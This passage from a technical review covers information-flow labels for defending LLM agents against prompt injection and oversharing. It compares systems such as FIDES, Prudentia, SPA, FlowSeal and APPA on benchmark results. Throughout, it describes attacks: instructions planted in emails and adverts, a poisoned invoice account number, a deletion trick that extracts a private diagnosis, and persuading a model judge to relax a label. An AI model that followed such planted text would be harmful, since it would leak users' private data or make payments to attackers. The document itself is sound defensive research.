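The rule for subtasks has the same form. An item *x* may enter a subtask's context window when *R* ⊆ readers(*x*), where *R* is the set of all recipients that the rule counts for that subtask. Costa and colleagues leave out one of those recipients, the model's provider, because they assume no adversary sees what passes between the agent and the model.

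### Variables and isolated readers

With labels and checks alone, a single untrusted email can stop the agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the context window. When part of a tool's result is more restricted than the window, the program stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The rest of the result stays visible. The model can give the variable's name to another tool, and the program fills in the content when it runs that tool. Ana's phone number could reach a booking form this way without the model seeing it.

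When the agent needs hidden text processed, for instance summarized, it can send the variable holding the text to an isolated model that has no tools. The program puts the isolated model's answer in a new variable with the same restrictions, so the planning model, which chooses the tool calls, still doesn't see it. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

The planning model can also open a variable, but the content and its label then enter the model's context window. To limit the damage malicious content can do, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. The software that generates the answer enforces the format, so a malicious email can't pass a paragraph of instructions through it. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three. The label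 also records the format, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text.

That limit applies to each answer separately. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, two yes/no answers combined still have the format "yes or no", so an agent that asks twenty questions about an email can learn up to twenty bits without the label changing. A cautious developer would also count the questions, much like adding up disclosures against a leakage budget.

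An isolated model without tools is of little use for browsing. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a looser arrangement: the isolated subagent may call tools, but the labels restrict those calls once it has read untrusted data. This would suit Ana's web search better, since the search subagent has to keep opening pages after reading the first one.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues use three requests to show what each mechanism adds. They treat a tool call as safe only if the model produced it from trusted input, and the emails are untrusted.

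| Request | Labels and checks only | With variables | With an isolated model | With yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to someone on Slack | Blocked | Works | Works | Works |
| Summarize them and send the summary | Blocked | Blocked | Works | Works |
| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Works if the policy accepts a one-bit answer |

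With labels and checks alone, the agent reads the emails, its context window becomes untrusted, and the program blocks the Slack message. With variables, the agent forwards the emails without reading them. To send a summary instead, it has the isolated model write one and sends the result without reading it. Costa and colleagues call both tasks data-independent, because the same fixed series of tool calls works whatever the emails contain.

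The meeting request is data-dependent because the right action depends on what the emails contain. The agent asks the isolated model whether any of them requests a meeting and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the agent has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

This still gives strangers some influence. Anyone can email Ana a meeting request, and that email will supply the event's details. An unwanted calendar entry is a nuisance, but if the agent handled payments the same way, a stranger could trigger a payment and supply the account number. A developer can prevent this by requiring trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision, but then the agent can't pay legitimate invoices that arrive by email.

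Restricted answers don't help with every request. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" could call for almost any action, so no short list of answers covers it and the agent has to read the text. The same would be true if the conference organizers emailed Ana a list of things to do before she arrives. She would have to approve the actions or vouch for the email.

### What FIDES cost in 2025

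Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. AgentDojo's attacks plant instructions in the data that tools return. The tested version of FIDES left out yes/no answers because most of the tasks don't need them.

With GPT-4o, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had marked three attacks as successful with the checks on, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them by hand. They excluded attacks if, for example, a policy had already blocked the tool call, or if the attack changed only the wording of an answer, such as by adding a recommendation to visit a particular place. FIDES isn't designed to stop changes in wording, but Ana would probably mind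 if a hotel had inserted praise for itself into her shortlist.

The table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack, as a plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Simple labels with policy checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with policy checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

FIDES's mechanisms without policy checks cause a loss of 23.7 points with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the loss as "only 6.3%", which is correct for o1, but it doesn't make clear that the figure is for that model.

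With GPT-4o, handling variables and isolated models accounted for most of the 34-point gap between the unprotected agent and full FIDES. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, the stronger model, that part of the gap shrank to about 6 points, but turning on the policy checks added another 17 points.

Better planning can't remove all of that second loss. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, and the tested version of FIDES could complete these only if it happened not to break a policy. With o1, it completed 56.2% of the banking tasks and 54.3% of the Slack tasks, close to the share of each that is data-independent. Some successes were lucky, so the match is only rough evidence of a ceiling. In one banking task, an agent asked about a New Year's gift couldn't read the payment descriptions, but correctly guessed that the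 gift was the only payment made on 1 January.

These models are old, and the tests hid only untrusted data in variables. The results show how protecting an agent from strangers' text affects its performance, but not how well it would perform if confidential data, such as Ana's surgery, were kept out of a search subtask.

### A rerun with GPT-5

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair to agents with labels. An unprotected agent is scored as if it could act freely, but many real products ask the user to approve consequential actions. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the policy check. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks an agent can complete without asking.

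A system called Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies. The model has to explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. It can also ask the user to vouch for the content, which makes the content trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can vouch for it once instead of giving ten separate approvals. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

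| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Simple labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any approvals, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the agent without labels completed with unlimited approvals. This is much better than the 2025 figures would suggest, but it depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. No real users took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every flagged call in a successful run.

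Labels also use more model time. Kolluri and colleagues could estimate costs only for GPT-4o. Averaged over the four settings, a task cost about 0.7 cents with simple labels, 2.2 cents with FIDES and 4.7 cents with Prudentia. They didn't record delays, but the average number of turns rose from 3.6 with simple labels to 5.7 with FIDES and 7.1 with Prudentia. They had not yet tried to reduce these costs, but suggested that running some calls in parallel would help.

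Prudentia also did well in WASP, a browser test that uses copies of GitLab and Reddit. The planning model could see a page's buttons and menus, but variables hid everything users had written. All the injections failed, the agent never needed an approval, and it completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, the user's tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read what the variables hid. The test therefore doesn't cover tasks like Ana's search for a physiotherapist, which consists almost entirely of reading.

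### Planning before reading anything

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) have the model write its complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, asking an isolated model to read something, or choosing between two branches. A program works out the labels for the whole plan and rejects it if any step would break a policy. The planning model never sees the results, so nothing the agent reads can change the plan.

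SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to save an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The plan is correct, but the money would go to the attacker. SPA has kept the "untrusted" label on the account number, so it rejects the payment. It would also reject payment of an honest invoice, because it has no way to mark data as verified.

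That strictness means the agent completes fewer tasks. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, switching on the labels reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the check rejected about 53% of runs. In a version that spread each task over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang don't report token use or delay. The planning model runs only once per request, which should save some time, but each isolated reading still needs a model call.

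The labels stopped few attacks because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 0.4% without labels to zero with them. The four that succeeded without labels were serious, though: three unauthorized transfers and a password change.

AgentDojo's standard attacks may also have become too easy to resist. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports tests of two other systems on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement. With recent models, zero successful attacks on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the labels add any protection.

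SPA's losses look much worse than Prudentia's, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which design choice is responsible. SPA used a much smaller model and checked the arguments of a call as well as the decision to make it. It also couldn't ask the user to vouch for anything or try again after a rejection.

### Telling the agent why a call failed

According to *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), an agent's second attempt after a blocked call matters a great deal. The paper's system records the user's request and every tool's inputs and outputs in database tables, and tracks which records each value came from. When a call breaks a policy, the system blocks it, tells the agent which condition failed and points to records it may use instead. The agent then has to write a database query that shows where its new values come from.

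In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. During checkout, the agent opens an email to get a verification code and finds an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. A call that adds the pills to the cart looks normal on its own. But the policy requires every product to come from the user's order history, so the system blocks the call and directs the agent back to the shirt.

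Summers and colleagues tested three responses to a blocked call on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark based on AgentDojo, using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. All three reduced successful attacks to about zero. Compared with an unprotected agent, stopping the task lowered the share of tasks completed by 36.2 percentage points, a generic warning lowered it by 10.5 points, and the specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%.

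Girrens and Wang withhold this kind of feedback because they worry that a model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed the check. This is a risk if the policy has a gap, because an agent under an attacker's influence would get many chances to find it. But if the policy fully covers the harmful action, more attempts won't get past it, and refusing all feedback mostly makes ordinary mistakes harder to fix. For a subtask that reads the open web, a reasonable compromise would be to give specific feedback but allow only a few attempts.

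The good results also depend on good policies. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the policies for each task from the request and the list of tools, using examples that the researchers had corrected. The researchers then checked the policies against the benchmark's requirements. A real assistant would need suitable policies within seconds of a new request and would have no benchmark requirements to check them against. Even in these tests, overly strict policies made Kimi K2.5 complete fewer AgentDojo tasks. The database check can't judge meaning, so some policies call a language model, for instance to decide whether a file contains a secret key.

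The approach also reduced disclosure on AgentLeak, the benchmark in which agents held far more private fields than they needed, lowering the average attack success rate of five models by 66.9 points. Summers and colleagues did not measure task completion there, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate disclosures the policies blocked. Their main results don't cover token use or delay either.

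### Labels that record whose information it is

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, whose main purpose is to protect privacy. The paper first shows how someone can extract private facts from an agent without planting instructions. In its scenario, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife wants to know. The ex-wife sends the agent a shared page of true and false entries about Mark and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but she can tell which entries are true because it leaves them in place.

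The agent had instructions to get Mark's consent before answering a request for information, but it didn't treat the clean-up as such a request, so it never asked him. This attack and two similar ones extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items.

FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. A program logs which records the agent reads and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the ex-wife's story can't influence it directly.

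FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues describe the overhead of FlowSeal's privacy functions as low. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the private items from an agent using PrivacyChecker and none from one using FlowSeal.

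The protection is weaker than a purely mechanical check because, although a program decides when to check, a language model decides whether the output reveals anything. Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes that model's mistakes. They also exclude prompt injection, the main attack FIDES is designed to stop. FIDES might not stop Shim and colleagues' attacks, because its policies may allow a disclosure when no untrusted text has influenced the agent. They give a different reason, that FIDES's language model enforces the policies, but in Costa and colleagues' design an ordinary program does that.

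### How labels fit contextual integrity

FIDES's labels express only part of what contextual integrity requires.

| Parameter | In FIDES's labels | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The set of permitted readers | The recipient's role, such as employer or physiotherapist |
| Sender | Possible writers, which show where the data came from | Which subtask is passing the data on now |
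| Subject | Missing | The person each record is about |
| Information type | Missing, since the format separates a yes from a paragraph but not a diagnosis from an address | Categories such as health or travel |
| Transmission principle | Missing | Rules about purpose, consent and later use |

The system also needs a way to determine each reader set. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients. That rule would often be wrong for Ana. Her travel dates arrived in an email from the conference organizers, so the hotel wouldn't be a permitted reader, even though she wants it to have them.

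FIDES avoids this problem with a more permissive policy, which the tests used for most tools that send messages. The agent may send data to someone outside the reader set as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues reason that such a disclosure is presumably intentional. This makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't prevent oversharing. The shopping agents in SPILLAGE disclosed irrelevant facts without being attacked, and Ana's agent could mention her surgery to the hotel in the same way. A stricter policy that also requires every recipient to be a permitted reader would block that disclosure, but it would also block her dates until someone added the hotel to the permitted readers.

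A developer could instead label each fact with its permitted pairs of recipient and purpose. Ana's dates might carry the pairs "hotel, booking" and "manager, planning leave", while the surgeon's message would carry neither. When the agent combined two facts, the program would keep only the pairs that both facts allowed, so the usual way of combining labels would still work. The program should set the purpose from Ana's request before the agent reads anything from outside, because otherwise a web page could supply a purpose that permits sharing her request wouldn't.

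The newer systems already apply parts of contextual integrity. In one of Summers and colleagues' policies, the agent's final answer may include a social security number only if it belongs to the patient named in the user's request. This rule covers the subject, the type of information and the purpose. In FlowSeal, an agent must name the private records it would share, the recipient, the purpose and the channel, and the owner can then consent.

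FlowSeal's formal rules are less precise about what that consent covers. They apply it to the requested records but also move the recipient to a trusted group that may always receive messages. If Ana let a physiotherapist see one scan, an implementation that applied the trusted-group rule literally would let the physiotherapist see the rest of her records too. The program should store each approval with the records and purpose it covers.

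Even precise labels can't show when individually harmless facts together reveal something private. If the hotel may read each of Ana's requests about her room, it may also read all of them together, even when the combination reveals her surgery. An agent that uses labels therefore still needs a record of what each recipient already knows.

### What the sequence of calls reveals

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means protected data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to have it. An observer can still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Suppose Ana's agent reads the surgeon's message and visits a clinic's website only if the message recommends a follow-up. The request to the website contains nothing from the message, but the clinic can infer from the visit that someone may need treatment.

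Non-interference, a stronger guarantee, would require everything an observer sees to be the same whatever the private data contain. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything private could use almost no tools with visible effects.

SPA comes closer to it by giving every step inside a branch the label of the condition that leads there. The visit to the clinic's website would therefore carry the restrictions on the surgeon's message, and SPA would reject the plan unless the website was cleared to receive information that sensitive. That protects the secret but prevents the agent from doing what Ana asked.

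None of the three designs covers what an observer can learn from timing or network traffic, which is a significant gap for a browsing subtask.

An agent can reduce what its choices reveal by taking the same visible steps in every case. For example, it could run the same broad search for clinics whenever Ana travels and make the choice on her device. The sites would receive the same visits whether or not she needed treatment. However, the agent would load more pages than necessary on most trips, and booking a clinic would still reveal the choice.

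## When labels spread too far and how to relax them

Labels that can only become more restrictive will eventually block harmless actions. Suppose one agent makes six tool calls for Ana in Lyon. It reads the conference programme, reads her surgeon's message, checks the weather, looks up tram times, finds a restaurant and books a physiotherapist. If the program labels the whole context window, the last five calls all carry the restrictions on the surgeon's message, although the weather, tram and restaurant calls have nothing to do with her knee. The program may then block the tram lookup because the transport company isn't allowed to read the surgeon's message.

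This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that label creep can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

Dividing the work between agents reduces the spread. If a second agent reads the surgeon's message and passes the result only to the final booking step, two of the six calls, the reading and the booking, carry the label. But the clinic still can't learn what treatment Ana wants until something relaxes the label on that fact.

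### A simulation of agent networks

In November 2026, Gregory, Domico and colleagues made the same kind of count for thousands of simulated tasks in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their measure of loss is

loss = calls that introduce or carry the sensitive label / all calls

In the example above, dividing the work reduces the loss from 5/6 to 2/6.

Most of the tests used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. Each task was a graph, with an arrow from one call to another if the second needed the first's result. The simulator usually assigned the calls at random to five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. It then ran the calls in many valid orders.

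The researchers compared nine layouts: a mesh linking every agent to every other, a ring, a star with a central hub, a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. They also calculated an ideal layout for each task, which linked exactly the agents that had to exchange results.

The simulation assumes that an agent that receives anything sensitive keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task, even if it only forwards the result. Direct links help because results don't have to pass through other agents. Layouts with a larger share of the possible links had lower losses (a correlation of −0.96). With four sensitive calls, the loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal.

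Using more agents also reduced the loss, but it added links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of twenty has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the loss in every layout. No layout eliminated the loss, because a call that needs a sensitive result has to carry the label.

None of these tests used a language model, and the loss counts labelled calls, not failed tasks. A labelled call may be acceptable, for example if it only reads another private file, but blocking one call can ruin the whole task if that call makes the booking. The correlation is a rank correlation across only nine layouts.

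The mesh's advantage may not hold for real agents. In the simulation, an extra link never carries anything the task doesn't require, but El Yagoubi and colleagues found an agent sending a patient's complete medical record to another agent that didn't need it. Gregory and colleagues also suggest that a sparse random network can come close to the mesh with 70% fewer links. However, their example network had 70% of the possible links, which is only 30% fewer.

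For Ana, the results support giving one agent access to her mailbox and sending its result to the booking subtask without passing it through the main agent.

### Tracking what influenced an answer

A restricted document often has no effect on the model's answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose dropping the labels of such documents. Their system first answers from all the documents, *C*. It then takes only the documents that a less restrictive label would allow, *C*′, and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer, *y*, from those. The less restrictive label is acceptable if

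*U*(*y* | *C*) − *U*(*y* | *C*′) ≤ λ

where *U* is higher the more probable the model finds the answer, and λ is a tolerance set by the developer. The system then discards the original answer and generates a new one from *C*′ alone.

That last step makes the method safe. If the system wrongly decides that the surgeon's message didn't matter, Ana may get a worse answer, but the new answer can't repeat anything from the message. A small leak remains because the choice of label still depends on the restricted documents. Someone who sees that the system released an answer can infer that those documents made little difference to it.

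*AgentKernel* (2026) gives each item in an agent's memory the labels of the passages that support it, instead of the most restrictive label in the session. This is riskier because an attacker can write text that obscures which passage supports what, and the item can then get a label that is too permissive.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested their method on 40 handwritten conversations with an agent, 20 of which allowed a less restrictive label. The method found that label in 17 cases with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. On a larger set of questions about news articles, the method found a less restrictive label in only 57% of the cases that allowed one with the small model and 39% with the large one. These models are very old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

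The amount of extra work depends on the labels. If there are only two, such as "secret" and "public", the system needs one extra check and one new answer. But 14 documents with unrelated labels can form 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, and although the search skips many of them, it can still require many model calls. Ana's mailbox is closer to the second case, because different people are allowed to read different emails. An attacker can also add distracting material that keeps the label restrictive. The method can't help with the physiotherapist, because the surgeon's message actually affects which treatment to book.

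### Reading in a disposable branch

An agent can also avoid a restrictive label by delegating the reading. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to confirm that Alice Chen's employee record is on file, log a ticket, and send a routine update to the whole company. If the agent opens the confidential record itself, it can no longer send the update, although the update has nothing to do with Alice.

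With APPA, the agent opens the record in a branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, then takes on the record's restrictions. When the branch finishes, the program discards what the branch read, and the main conversation keeps its old label.

The main agent fixes the format of the branch's answer before the branch reads any untrusted material. The answer can contain a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list, but no free text. Like the restricted answers in FIDES, this controls the form of an answer without making it true. A malicious bug report can still make the branch return "minor" for a serious fault, and a yes or no can reveal a secret. The developer therefore has to decide whether to trust the returned value and who may read it, but only for a few fields instead of a whole document.

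APPA's branches also don't hide Ana's information from a browsing subtask, because they copy the conversation so far. A branch that opened a clinic's website would start with everything the main agent knew about her surgery. The inherited label should stop the branch from sending those facts out, but it might also stop the search. Ana's web search needs a new context window containing only the approved facts.

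Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models and two sets of instructions, one of which encouraged the agent to obey commands in the text it read. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark with 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. The table shows the range of results across models and instructions.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with APPA | Successful attacks without protection | Successful attacks with APPA |
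|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 83.3–97.5% | 64.2–76.7% | 11.7–66.7% | 0 of 720 runs |
| Bench-Corp | 88–93% | 87–91% | 30–38% | 0 of 600 runs |

APPA stopped every attack in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeat only 44 tasks. It completed noticeably fewer tasks on AgentThreatBench, mostly because it completed just under half of the runs in which the agent had to answer from a memory that might contain planted text. More than half of those failures came from three tasks in which the agent answered correctly but without the exact phrase the scoring program required, so the real loss is probably smaller.

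On Bench-Corp, removing the branches reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate from 88.0% to 56.5%, with no successful attacks in either case. This is good evidence that branches can recover tasks that labels would otherwise block. But the researchers designed Bench-Corp to exercise these mechanisms, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

### Asking a person to approve the exception

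If a call still fails its check, the program can ask Ana. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call and changes no labels, so it can't authorize anything later. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, ties each release to the agent, the destination, the exact content and the versions of the source data. If text on a web page led the agent to add Ana's painkillers to a form she had already approved, the approval would no longer apply.

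Kolluri and colleagues let users of Prudentia, their agent that plans around its labels, vouch for untrusted content. They considered a matching option to lower the secrecy of private data, but left it out. They argue that whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation, so the user should approve the particular action rather than grant a general permission.

Prudentia's low approval counts come from tests that used FIDES's more permissive policy for sending data. A rule that protected Ana from oversharing would flag many more calls, so she would have to make such decisions more often. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval request to future work, but suggest showing the labels and where the data came from, since an attacker can't change the labels.

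### Declassification under a stated rule

Ana may not want to answer the same question for every clinic. Declassification uses a rule written in advance to relax the secrecy of data. The equivalent for trust, called endorsement, lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified source could justify an exception, for example when a known maintainer has signed technical documentation.

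One of the Bench-Corp tasks shows how declassification works. The agent has to email the name of Alice Chen's onboarding buddy, which is in a confidential personnel file. An approved program removes the private details, and the result gets a label that allows the agent to send it. If the program misses a private detail, that detail gets the new label too, and later checks will let it through. Kravchenko and colleagues didn't measure how often their redaction program made such mistakes.

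### What can still be proved after a relaxation

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows which guarantees still hold when labels are relaxed. It defines a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label for trust and secrecy. A program can copy a conversation into a temporary branch or clear it, so a developer can build isolated readers without a fixed division into two models. The researchers proved their results in Lean, which checks proofs by computer.

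Suppose an agent runs twice, with inputs that differ only in a secret. A language model's answers vary randomly, so each run has a range of possible visible results with their own probabilities, μ and ν. For programs without relaxations, the proof implies that

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (*d*(μ) + *d*(ν)) / 2

where Δ is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, and *d* is the probability that a run never finishes, for instance because a check stops it. If every run finishes, the visible results have exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If 4% of runs fail to finish in each case, Δ is at most 0.04. Unlike FIDES's guarantee, this one also covers what an observer could infer from the actions the agent chose.

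An endorsement changes a value's trust and leaves its secrecy alone:

(untrusted, secret) → (trusted, secret)

Once a program contains endorsements, the theorem no longer limits how strangers' text can influence trusted actions. But secrets still can't reach public results, whatever the strangers write or the program endorses. Conversely, if a program declassifies data, the guarantee about trust still holds, but the guarantee about secrecy doesn't.

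This matters for Ana because her agent has to relax secrecy. If it declassifies the words "knee rehabilitation", the theorem doesn't prove that only those words are released. To ensure that, a developer needs a further control, such as a release limited to the exact text and destination.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of endorsement with an agent called Randori on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo. Randori writes its plan and practises on an artificial account before it touches the real one, so it chooses its endorsements before reading anything from outside. With endorsement, it completed 36 of 48 runs using Qwen3.7-plus and 31 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsement, it completed 30 and 26. A drop is plausible because some tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, but both drops are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 20 percentage points.

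Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori with endorsement. About two thirds of the attacks needed actions that would never appear in the agent's plan, so a fairer count is 2 of the remaining 423. Both successful attacks involved the same request, to read a file and make the payment it described. The plan had already endorsed the file's contents, which the attacker had replaced. Blocking endorsement stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill.

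### A reason for relaxing a label

A theorem can show what relaxing a label puts at risk, but not whether Ana's clinic should have the information. Contextual integrity can supply a reason for sharing or withholding it. *Agent libOS* cites a standard way to classify declassification rules by what a program releases, who may release it, and where and when the release may happen. These categories match the parameters of contextual integrity fairly well.

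| Question | Parameter | Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Information type | "Knee rehabilitation", without the surgeon's message |
| Who? | Sender and subject | The booking subtask, with Ana's agreement |
| Where? | Recipient | The chosen clinic's booking form |
| When? | Transmission principle | Once, only to make this booking |

The rule permits one flow and otherwise keeps the fact restricted. If the program instead relabelled "knee rehabilitation" as public, the calendar subtask could put it where Ana's colleagues would see it.

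A language model could make this judgement each time, but that is unsafe if the model has already read untrusted text. If a hotel falsely claimed that guests must declare recent operations, the model might believe it and relax the label on Ana's surgery. The ordinary program that checks labels would then allow the message, so an attacker could get past the check just by persuading the model.

*GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each part of the context window influenced the output, then gives the estimates and other evidence to a language model that returns "allow" or "deny". If that evidence includes the attacker's text, the attacker may influence the decision.

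A separate judge that doesn't read the conversation, like the one Shim and colleagues use in FlowSeal, is safer. But a model that has read a malicious page may have written the output under review, and that output could include text meant to persuade the judge.

The safest way to use a model here is to let it block a release but never approve one. *Agent libOS* uses its classifiers this way, as grounds to block an action or refer it to someone. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a model's explanation point to relevant evidence but not approve a release. If the model wrongly blocks a release, Ana has to answer a question, whereas a wrong approval could disclose her surgery.

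A model could also help to write the labels before a task begins. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a system for retrieving documents, tests this by replacing the human labeller with a language model, while a fixed program still makes each access decision. Of its 2,520 test requests, 2,261 should be refused, so a system that refused everything would be right 89.7% of the time. Tests of such a labeller should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful releases separately. The labeller also mustn't follow a document's claims about who may read it.

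If the program fixes the rule for Ana's booking before any subtask opens a web page, the rule can't name the clinic and has to describe it, for example as "a physiotherapy clinic from the search results". But those results come from the open web, where anyone can call themselves a physiotherapist. Before the program releases the reason for her visit, it should check the clinic against a professional register, or show Ana the clinic's name and ask whether to release it.
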